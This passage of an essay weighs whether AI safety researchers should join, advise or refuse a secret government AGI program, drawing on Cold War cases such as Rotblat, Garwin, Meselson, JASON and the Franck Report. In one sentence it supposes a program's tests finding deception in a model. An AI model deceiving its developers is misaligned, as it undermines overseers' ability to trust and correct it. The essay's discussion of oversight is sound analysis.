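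The treaty also gave them less than they wanted. Pauling had called for an end to nuclear tests, but the treaty let governments continue testing underground and did not slow the growth of their arsenals. According to the publisher's summary of *Redefining Science* (2016), by the historian Paul Rubinson, the US government "ultimately withstood" the scientists' efforts at disarmament. According to *Containing science*, the thesis behind the book, officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments. When scientists made technical arguments, officials promoted other scientists who disagreed. Sometimes the government took over its critics' arguments. The thesis calls the outcome a "consistent defeat" of scientists' dissent.

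Rubinson's verdict covers government advisers such as Wiesner and Hans Bethe as well as public campaigners such as Pauling, so it does not favour working inside government either. Both groups failed to achieve disarmament, but the outsiders have a good claim to part of the success in getting fallout out of the air. According to the History News Network, the average level of strontium 90 in baby teeth fell by half in the four years after the test ban.

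A campaign against a secret AGI program would lack two advantages that the campaign against nuclear fallout had. Anyone with a suitable laboratory could measure fallout from bomb tests, but a dangerous model on a classified network might leave no trace outside it. Critics would have to rely on released models, accidents and leaks. The fallout campaigners also had more time. Six years passed between Pauling's first appeal and the test ban treaty, and scientists had been warning about fallout even earlier. If Aschenbrenner is right that the crucial decisions would come within about a year, a similar campaign would have to begin well before the program did.

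### Refusing even if joining would help

Someone who objects to complicity thinks that helping a project they believe is wrong would make them partly responsible for it, even if the project would be slightly worse without them. They therefore do not need to show that refusing will change anything.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took this position after the Second World War. A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947, according to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*.

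In his letter *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) accepted that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but he thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not always innocent. He believed guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Because he did not want to take part in that, he had to consider who received his ideas. He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it.

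Wiener knew his refusal would not stop the missile. The government owned the paper, and he told the company's researcher to ask the government for it. He called his protest "pro forma" and valued it mainly as a chance to raise the moral question in front of other scientists. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists, but Fenwick (1947), a writer on the far left, saw it as unusual. In *Pure Science*, he called the refusal honorable, and more noteworthy because most scientists seemed content with their new prestige and higher salaries. He also thought it was "of limited utility", and that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic. His criticism is fair if a refusal is meant to slow a weapon down, because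 one person can rarely withhold something that others can supply. That is why physicists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s organised a boycott of its funds. But the criticism does not count against Wiener's wish to avoid taking part himself.

An AI safety researcher who turns down a government job but keeps publishing may still help the program, since its staff can read the papers. Wiener's pledge would rule out some of that publishing too. Few safety researchers would go so far, because the same papers could help everyone else make AI safer. Most of those who refuse to join on grounds of complicity must therefore think that working for a program is worse than knowingly producing research it can use. That seems reasonable, since an employee takes instructions and shares in the program's purpose, but the difference is one of degree.

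#### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the problem in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He is in poor health, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he replies that if George refuses, the work will continue and the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably speed up the research. He wants George to have the job partly because this other man alarms him.

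A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and would tell George to accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. He also objected that utilitarians would find it obvious, because they leave out the special responsibility he thought people have for their own actions. On their view, George is as responsible for what the keener chemist does if George refuses as he is for his own actions.

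Williams tied this to integrity. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life. A utilitarian treats that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase total satisfaction. Williams thought this demand absurd, because meeting it would cut George off from the convictions that make his actions his own.

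One utilitarian reply is that George's refusal is self-indulgent, since the people whom the weapons might kill have much more at stake than he does. Williams answered that this treats George's revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, when it is a judgment that the work is wrong. If George saw it as just a feeling, he would have accepted the utilitarian view before the argument began.

Others add further consequences to the calculation, such as the chance that the job would harden George or prevent him from doing better work later. Williams thought people often made such claims on weak evidence to reach a respectable answer, and he did not believe they would change the result here. Utilitarians can also say that their theory is a test of which acts are right and does not require people to go through life calculating. George might do more good in the long run by keeping to firm principles.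 Williams replied to a similar defence that the theory then offers little help to someone deciding what to do.

Williams did not think that personal commitments should always take priority. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. So even the best-known critic of the utilitarian answer allowed that saving enough lives, with enough certainty, could justify taking part in something terrible.

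The stakes for a safety researcher with an offer from an AGI program could be far higher than Jim's. But Jim knows exactly what he will achieve, while the researcher might be weighing a very small and uncertain reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The researcher's choice is easier than George's in one respect. George would have to develop weapons and could do good only by doing the job badly, whereas a safety researcher could believe in the work without believing in the employer. Complicity is a stronger objection for someone who thinks nobody should build AGI, or who expects officials to misuse a system that obeys them, than for someone who mainly fears that the program will be careless.

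Williams also stipulated that the keener chemist would get the job if the first refused. Real researchers cannot be so sure that someone worse would replace them, and those who already want the job have a motive to believe it.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in early 1944 and left at the end of that year. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not get a bomb. Rotblat did not publicly explain his decision to leave for some forty years, until his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*.

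Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally. He also talked with the physicist Niels Bohr, who already foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

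Rotblat stayed for several more months. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he said he had been very unhappy about the work but could not rule out that German scientists would find a shortcut. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Chadwick told him in November 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat immediately asked to leave.

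The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but the meeting had nothing to do with the project, and Chadwick had given him permission. The agents had also invented conversations, but they had dated them, so he could show that they were false. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train, and he never got it back.

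#### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they did not leave when he did. From conversations before and long after, Rotblat gathered several explanations:

- Most often, they were curious. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some were willing to wait longer, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. They would work to prevent its further use once there was peace.
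- Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

He thought even these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was judging from memory, and as the one who had left, so his proportions may be unfair. But the CERN Courier also finds that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

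Researchers who plan to join an AGI program and leave if it goes wrong may not leave when the time comes. At Los Alamos, the main reason for joining was the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When that threat disappeared, almost everyone found another reason to stay. An AGI program would offer similar reasons. A researcher who joined because China seemed close to AGI might learn that it was not, but by then be absorbed in the work or worried about a new rival. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when his condition for taking part no longer held, though even he hesitated for months. Researchers who do not trust themselves to do the same have a good reason not to join.

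#### What his departure changed

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the laboratory tested the following July. He had to keep his reasons secret from his colleagues, so his resignation could hardly have persuaded them, and it lost most of the value it might have had as a protest. Someone who turned down an AGI program at the start could at least explain why, unless the offer itself involved secrets.

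Leaving did change the rest of Rotblat's life. He concluded that even pure research is soon put to some use, and he wanted to choose that use himself, so he moved into medical physics and spent his career at a medical college and hospital. He also helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy. From 1954 he studied the fallout from bomb tests. His calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity, and press coverage of them added to public anger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

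This work brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and led to the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. There he found former colleagues from the Manhattan Project who had stayed until the end and now shared his fears. Scientists at the conferences could discuss weapons with the other side without negotiating for their governments. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash each received half of the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics.

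It is harder to say how much Pugwash achieved. It won a prize for its "efforts", but that doesn't show how effective they were. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) agree with another historian that remarkably little is known about the policies and impact of such international groups during the Cold War.

Rotblat's career only partly supports the case for staying outside, because his time at Los Alamos helped make him a useful critic. He learned about the hydrogen bomb there, and that knowledge was part of why he campaigned. He also wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

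## The case for cleared advisers and a division of labour

Rotblat could criticise nuclear weapons only after he left the Manhattan Project, and by then he could no longer see what the project was doing. A cleared adviser tries to keep both access and the freedom to object. Advisers earn their living elsewhere, so an official who dislikes their advice cannot easily end their careers.

People who favour this arrangement usually think some safety researchers should work inside the program and others outside it. Insiders know what the program is doing but often cannot change it, while outsiders can pressure it through Congress and the press but may get the facts wrong. If each group supplies what the other lacks, the best place for the next researcher depends on where the others already are. If forty researchers work in the program and two criticise it publicly, the field probably needs another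 critic more than another employee.

The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel give the fullest statement of this view in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). They studied American disputes over a supersonic airliner, missile defence, pesticides, biological weapons and several other technologies. They found that in every case officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. Scientists' public statements and actions influenced the outcome far more than their confidential advice to officials.

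They still wanted scientists to advise the government, but they thought advisers should speak in public more often and many more scientists should work outside government. The chapter *Organizing for Public Interest Science* calls it a mistake that scientists had left their public responsibilities mostly to official advisers.

Their sample favours this conclusion, because they chose disputes that had become national debates. If confidential advice had stopped a bad project, there would have been no debate to study. In an earlier article in *Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) also acknowledged the opposite bias, writing that they could just as easily have listed public protests by scientists that had little effect.

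### When confidential advice works

Information reaches the leaders of a large bureaucracy through several layers of subordinates, and each layer can leave something out. Outside advisers can get past those layers, as Primack and von Hippel explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. They can also risk displeasing officials because they have secure jobs elsewhere. An AGI program would probably need such advisers, since a worrying test result might pass through several managers before it reached the director.

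Their best example is a 1963 report on pesticides by the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of mostly part-time advisers to the White House. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* published parts of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which described the harm that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife and might do to people. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist on the committee, handed out copies at its next meeting and pressed for an inquiry.

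A panel met over eight months and questioned Agriculture Department officials, company scientists and Carson, who struck the members as more moderate than her book. The panel recommended that the government aim to eliminate the use of persistent toxic pesticides. When President Kennedy released the report in May 1963, he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations.

The panel had a president who wanted its advice and was willing to publish it. It also had the help of Carson's book. Primack and von Hippel think that without the book, the government would probably have kept listening to committees that saw little danger. Even so, the Agriculture Department ignored the panel's protests and sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. Outside groups needed another decade to curb the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides.

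At other times officials invoked their advisers' authority to defend programs the advisers had criticized. William Magruder, who ran the supersonic transport program, assured Congress that the government's scientific authorities expected no significant harm to the environment. But a panel of President Nixon's review committee had found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the sonic booms intolerable.

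An advisory committee could also adjust its conclusions. In October 1969 Robert Finch, the health secretary, banned cyclamates (artificial sweeteners that had caused cancer in animals) from food but let companies sell them as drugs for diabetes and obesity. He then called together a committee, which agreed that the medical benefits outweighed the risk. After a damaging congressional investigation, the committee met again. Von Hippel and Primack report that it had essentially no new evidence, but this time it found no acceptable evidence that the drugs worked.

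A researcher whom officials ask to advise an AGI program could look for the same warning signs by checking whether the officials have already decided and whether anyone outside their office will be able to read the advice. If they have decided and nobody else can read it, they may mainly want to use the researcher's name to make the decision look credible.

### Whether to speak out

An adviser who objects in public will probably lose access, and someone more compliant may take the seat. Most advisers therefore stay quiet. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel take this worry seriously but think it rests on a misjudgment. People in politics often have to cut their hopes tenfold once they see how hard it is to achieve anything. An adviser in the middle of a fight has already lowered their hopes for that issue but not for future ones. Staying quiet to preserve influence therefore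 looks better than it is, and the adviser may stay quiet every time.

Advisers also defended confidentiality on principle. Some compared themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients silence. Primack and von Hippel replied that this comparison makes the executive branch an opponent of Congress and the public, with nearly all the lawyers on one side. Others said that voters had elected the president to make policy, so an adviser's only duty was to inform him. Primack and von Hippel called this the "elected dictatorship" theory of government and answered that advisers remain citizens and that their special knowledge gives them greater duties to the public.

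They proposed that advisers should speak out when a policy may threaten public health and welfare, and when officials obstruct public debate by suppressing or misrepresenting information. These rules are demanding, because almost any safety researcher who doubted an AGI program would think it threatened public welfare, and officials would hesitate to confide in someone who had promised to speak out about it.

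Many advisers thought the loss of trust was too great. Mervis writes in *Mr. President, What About...?* that presidential science advice must be confidential to be useful, although advisers' authority ultimately comes from public acceptance of their expertise. In 1972 Congress tried to open the system with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which required committees to announce their meetings and let the public see their papers. Harvey Brooks, a longtime adviser, found having to announce agendas in advance particularly troublesome, according to the abstract of his *Issues in High-Level Science Advising*. The act would do little to open a secret AGI program, because it exempts classified matters.

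### Richard Garwin and the supersonic transport

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to funding the development of a supersonic airliner. By 1969 its design weight had more than doubled to 750,000 pounds, and its sonic boom was well above the original limit. Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office. Senior officials ran one, and their working panels returned highly unfavourable reports. Garwin led the other, a group of outside experts who recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support.

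Nixon announced in September 1969 that he would go ahead anyway. He kept Garwin's report secret, saying that people who prepare reports for a president expect them to stay confidential. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, Primack and von Hippel doubt this explanation because earlier administrations had used it to withhold reports that the advisers themselves wanted to publish. Primack and von Hippel think presidents mostly want to avoid arming their critics.

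Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had mentioned the report in public, and several congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He gave his own opinion of the aircraft, supported it from public sources, and did not disclose what his panel had written. He compared himself to "a lawyer who has many clients" and who may serve one as long as he does not use what he learned from another.

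This left him plenty to say. As Primack and von Hippel recount in *The Supersonic Transport*, Garwin described how Boeing had repeatedly missed the terms of its contract and the Federal Aviation Administration had issued easier ones each time. He calculated that the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project.

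DuBridge had also opposed the aircraft in private, writing in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise it. A year later he told a congressman "I am a soldier" and said he would support the president's decision. His job left him less room to dissent than Garwin had, but did not quite rule it out. Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, warned a congressional committee in May 1970 about airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. He was the only important administration official to give damaging testimony.

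Opponents of the aircraft sued for Garwin's report. In *Soucie v. David*, an appeals court held that the government could withhold factual information only if it was inseparable from policymaking. The report became public, but only long after Congress had cancelled the aircraft.

#### What Garwin added

Publishing the report in 1969 might not have changed the result. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' unfavourable review released that year, and Congress still approved the money by a large margin. Opinion moved when the aircraft became a national issue. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He worked in his spare time from public information and sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would hit. The environmental movement took up the cause, and some politicians found it a useful issue in the 1970 elections.

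The House passed the funding by only 176 to 172 in 1970. The Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 that December, and the project ended a few months later. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman argues that the booms themselves were the key to the opponents' victory. Primack and von Hippel consider both insiders and outsiders indispensable, but say Congress mainly decided it had better uses for the money. Garwin probably made the opposition harder to dismiss, but he would have had much less effect without a campaign that had already made Congress want to hear him.

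His rule about sources would be much less useful to an adviser in a secret AGI program. The airliner was a civilian project, so people could openly discuss its contract, noise and economics. An AI adviser who used only public information might have almost nothing relevant to say, and prepublication review could delay even that.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for his work on how DNA copies itself, spent the summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him to European nuclear defence. He soon decided he could not contribute much to it in one summer and switched to chemical and biological weapons, which no civilian agency had seriously reviewed.

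Officials gave him a lot of secret information, and the Army showed him round Fort Detrick, its main biological warfare laboratory. He learned that a series of small changes had moved the country away from its policy of using such weapons only in retaliation. In 1956, for instance, the Army had removed that restriction from its field manual. Spending on the weapons more than tripled under Kennedy.

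Meselson wrote a sharply critical report, and the agency apparently filed it and forgot it. He had used a lot of secret material to give the report authority, but later thought this might have weakened it, because fewer people could read it. An adviser to an AGI program could easily make the same mistake, since the most alarming evidence would often be the most restricted.

Meselson kept advising the agency and at first avoided publicity because he feared it would interest other countries in the weapons. By 1966 the United States was using herbicides and tear gas on a huge scale in Vietnam, and he changed his mind. He and a colleague, John Edsall, organised a petition asking the White House to review its policy. They began with moderate scientists, expecting liberals to follow, and had collected about 5,000 signatures by February 1967, but President Johnson seems to have ignored the petition.

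*Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how Meselson benefited from his security clearance without ever making classified information public. The clearance let him check that no secret fact would refute his public arguments, and it gave him standing with officials. One drawback was that Seymour Hersh, whose 1968 book exposed much of the weapons program, chose not to ask him for information because doing so might have endangered the clearance.

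#### Why Nixon acted

Nixon took office in January 1969 with no stake in the expansion of chemical and biological weapons under Kennedy and Johnson. His assistant Henry Kissinger had been Meselson's neighbour in Cambridge, so Meselson had a route to the president. In April Meselson briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. Nixon ordered a full review in June. Meselson did not take part in it directly, but he circulated papers and helped to organise a conference on the subject.

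On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare altogether and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. Much besides Meselson had pushed him towards this:

- In March 1968 nerve gas drifted from an Army test in Utah and killed more than 6,000 sheep. The Army denied responsibility for months and admitted it only gradually.
- Television documentaries and Hersh's book made the weapons controversial, and anger about Vietnam helped.
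- In the summer of 1969 a Senate committee voted to remove all the money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons.
- The Army had another accident, this time in Okinawa, which revealed that it was storing nerve gas at bases around the world.

The weapons were also easy to give up, because they were slow to take effect on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Meselson argued that if the country developed cheap weapons of mass destruction, it would only make them easier for small states and terrorists to get. An AGI program's leaders would probably think AGI much harder to give up.

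The strongest evidence of Meselson's personal influence comes from a smaller decision. Nixon's announcement left unclear the status of toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, though chemists can make some of them artificially. The review gave Nixon three choices: keep toxins, keep only those that could be made synthetically, or renounce them all. None of his government advisers recommended renouncing them all, according to Primack and von Hippel, but Meselson and other critics did, and Nixon chose that option. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, which introduces an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit for the choice. That may be too generous, but he clearly mattered more to this decision than to the one in November, when many other pressures favoured the same outcome.

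### JASON and who picks the advisers

Garwin and Meselson depended on invitations from officials, who tend to invite people who share their views. Primack and von Hippel cite Anne Cahn's study of the scientists who advised on missile defence in the 1960s. Cahn found that, with very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers who supported missile defence also advised the Pentagon, and the only Pentagon advisers who opposed it also advised the president.

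Advisers can resist this if they choose their own colleagues. In 1969 the Army planned to send 27,000 tons of poison-gas weapons across the country by rail and sink them at sea. After a public outcry, the National Academy of Sciences formed a panel under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. The Academy's president, who also chaired the Pentagon's top science advisory committee, tried to pick the other members. Kistiakowsky insisted on picking them himself and included Meselson. Two days after the panel reported that the plan was dangerous, the Army agreed to destroy most of the gas where it was.

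JASON is a permanent group with that kind of independence. It consists of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, who hold clearances and spend part of each summer on technical questions from government agencies. An agency can decide what to ask and whether to pay, but it cannot fill the group with people who will give the answer it wants, because the members elect new members.

In 2002 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, then JASON's main sponsor, wanted the group to admit three people the agency had chosen. JASON refused, and the agency ended its contract. A more senior Pentagon office took over the funding within months. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped JASON again, saying its needs had changed, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, gave the group a contract. JASON survived both times because it had more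 than one customer, which advisers to a single central AGI program might not have.

JASON chose its own members but could not control how officials used its advice. In 1966 a group of its members secretly studied the bombing of North Vietnam and found it ineffective. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, used their conclusions to argue against more bombing, but President Johnson was not persuaded. The Pentagon partly adopted their alternative, a barrier of electronic sensors, but also continued the bombing. One of the study's leaders told Primack and von Hippel "I was a dupe" and resigned from all his government advisory posts.

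### Serving at pleasure

The President's Science Advisory Committee had far more prestige than most advisers could hope for, but it existed only because presidents wanted it. In 1972 Nixon decided to end the White House science advisory system, according to David Beckler in *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising*, and the committee was gone in 1973. To explain its end, Beckler, who had been the committee's executive officer, points to strains between the White House and academics over Vietnam and to weaknesses the committee had throughout its life, rather than to Garwin's testimony.

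An adviser who stays silent in public to preserve influence may still lose it by giving honest advice in private. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled that most of the scientists had argued against a crash program of manned spaceflight, and that he had opposed a fast supersonic airliner that Johnson wanted. Relations with Johnson were already tense when he became president.

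Insiders and outsiders may also stop trusting each other, and the division of labour depends on some trust. A former science adviser told The Harvard Crimson that people still considered it "bad taste" for even part-time advisers to debate in public, and that Garwin had been criticised for doing so. Outsiders could be much harsher, and some JASON members at Columbia University received threatening calls and hate mail over the group's work on the war in Indochina.

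Scientists who advised the military on biological weapons also helped to discipline dissent among their colleagues, according to the abstract of Vogel's dissertation on Fort Detrick. Cleared AI researchers could do the same without meaning to. They might tell a critic that a worry was mistaken but be unable to say why, and the critic would have to decide whether to believe them. A researcher whom both sides already trusted would be unusually valuable in this role.

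### Terms to ask for before joining

A researcher has the most bargaining power before accepting a role. The table lists terms that a staff member or cleared adviser might request, with a judgment of whether the US government could honour each one.

| Term | Could a government honour it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written dissent stays with the advice and goes to whoever makes the final decision | Yes | The dissenter may not know whether it arrived |
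| Right to resign and say publicly that the reason was disagreement | Yes, with wording agreed in advance | The details will often be secret |
| No promise to avoid criticising the program | Yes | Secrecy rules still apply |
| Right to testify to Congress from public information | Yes | Officials may stop consulting the researcher |
| Right to correct officials who misdescribe the advice | Partly | The proof may be classified |
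| Access to all tests of a named system | Partly | Officials can move work to a new system or compartment |
| A post and clearance that officials cannot take away | No | Presidents can dissolve committees, and nobody has a right to a clearance |

A right to record dissent is the easiest to grant, because the record can stay secret. The State Department has had a channel for dissenting messages since 1971. Leaders do not have to change course when someone dissents, but the record makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

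Letting advisers speak in public also has precedents. In 1968 a White House panel led by Kenneth Pitzer warned that large underground nuclear tests in the Aleutian Islands might set off earthquakes and tidal waves. The government kept the report secret, but von Hippel and Primack note that the president's science adviser gave Pitzer permission to state his personal views. The physicists Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger publicly contradicted a Pentagon official who had cited their committee's secret report in support of a missile-defence system. They had no special agreement allowing this. An AI researcher would do better to get one, including a deadline for officials to declassify enough of the advice to settle any public dispute about it.

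The right to resign publicly needs careful wording. Los Alamos security officials forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and an AGI program might do the same unless it had promised otherwise. The two sides could agree on a sentence such as "I resigned because I disagreed with decisions about safety." This reveals no technical secret and might be enough to make Congress ask questions in a closed hearing.

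Private companies have sometimes demanded more silence than they needed to protect their secrets. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, says the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Departing employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. The company backed down after the agreements became public. Contractors on a government program could use similar clauses, so a researcher should ask to see any exit agreement along with the job offer.

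Researchers can take some precautions without anyone's permission. Saunders thinks anyone racing to build a dangerous technology should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. He also lists signs that a person can no longer uphold their principles, such as having important information withheld from them or seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. When that happens, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

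A researcher could write such a list before receiving a clearance, when it would contain no secrets, and give copies to a few friends. It might say, "I will leave if the program's own tests find deception and it trains a more capable model before anyone has explained the cause." The friends could not find out whether this had happened, but they could ask every few months whether the researcher had reread the list. The researcher could also publish it. A later resignation would suggest that the program had met one of the conditions, so officials might object to publication or withdraw the offer.

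## Whether scientists inside the bomb programs changed the decisions

The case for joining assumes that the people running a program will listen to scientists they trust. The nuclear weapons programs are the best-documented test of this assumption. Scientists in the American and Soviet programs tried several times to change what their governments built or how they used it, and many of the documents are now public. Some of these scientists could speak directly to a head of government.

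### Niels Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out much of the theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the bomb project in Britain. He then went to the United States, officially to help with the technical work, but mainly to get the United States and Britain to talk to Stalin about controlling atomic energy before the bomb was finished. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to fail after the war and an arms race to follow.

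Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes at length from his wartime memoranda. In March 1945 he suggested that governments need only ask one another what they would do if advances in physics called for exceptional measures. He did not propose giving Stalin any designs. He thought governments had to ask early, because an approach from a country that had already built up an arsenal would look like coercion.

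Bohr reached Roosevelt and Churchill through well-placed friends. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, agreed with him, and so did Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew Roosevelt. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, described what followed in lectures that The New York Review of Books later published. Roosevelt heard about the idea from Frankfurter early in 1944 and sent an encouraging word to London. But when Bohr met Churchill that spring, the prime minister and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, started bickering, and Bohr could hardly speak. In August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and came away greatly encouraged.

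Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Bohr had never suggested telling the world at that stage. Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had completely misunderstood him, but admitted that even wise men could easily fail to understand what Bohr was talking about.

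The people responsible for security did not share the leaders' suspicion of Bohr. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, discussed him with Roosevelt and Cherwell a few days after Hyde Park. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush explained how carefully officials had ensured Bohr's discretion, and both he and Cherwell told the president how useful Bohr had been. The next day Bush met General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who rarely gave a scientist the benefit of the doubt. Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that both men thought Bohr was unlikely to reveal the more secret matters.

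Their good opinion did not restore Bohr's access. He never spoke to Roosevelt again, and he tried and failed to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of his Hyde Park agreement with Churchill, according to a note to the State Department's text of the agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

Churchill's fears did have some basis. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow in a letter sent through the Soviet embassy, though Bohr declined. In November 1945, Beria told Stalin that Soviet intelligence had sent people to Denmark on a pretext to approach Bohr, because he was known to favour scientific exchange (*Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, 1945). That was after the war, and it does not show that Bohr was a risk in 1944. It is also not clear that Stalin would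 have accepted an offer. His spies had already told him about the bomb, so an offer would have revealed less than Churchill supposed and might also have achieved less than Bohr hoped.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb. Four physicists made up its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. They were supposed to connect the policymakers with everyone else in the laboratories.

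Ernest Lawrence suggested to the Interim Committee on 31 May 1945 that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee decided that the bomb should be used without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Participants at the same meeting also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists" (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

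Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to make plutonium. When he told his staff what the committee had concluded, they decided to send a second opinion. Seven of them finished that opinion, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on 11 June. The group included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote the draft.

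In the Franck Report, seven scientists argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb. Foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, Soviet territory almost certainly contained uranium, and a larger American arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack on American cities. The country would be safe only if governments trusted one another enough to agree to control atomic energy. Other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city. The scientists therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could consider using it with UN approval.

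The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the race would begin no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated, so the United States should keep the bomb secret and use the time to increase its lead. This argument was shrewd because a general with no interest in world government could accept it.

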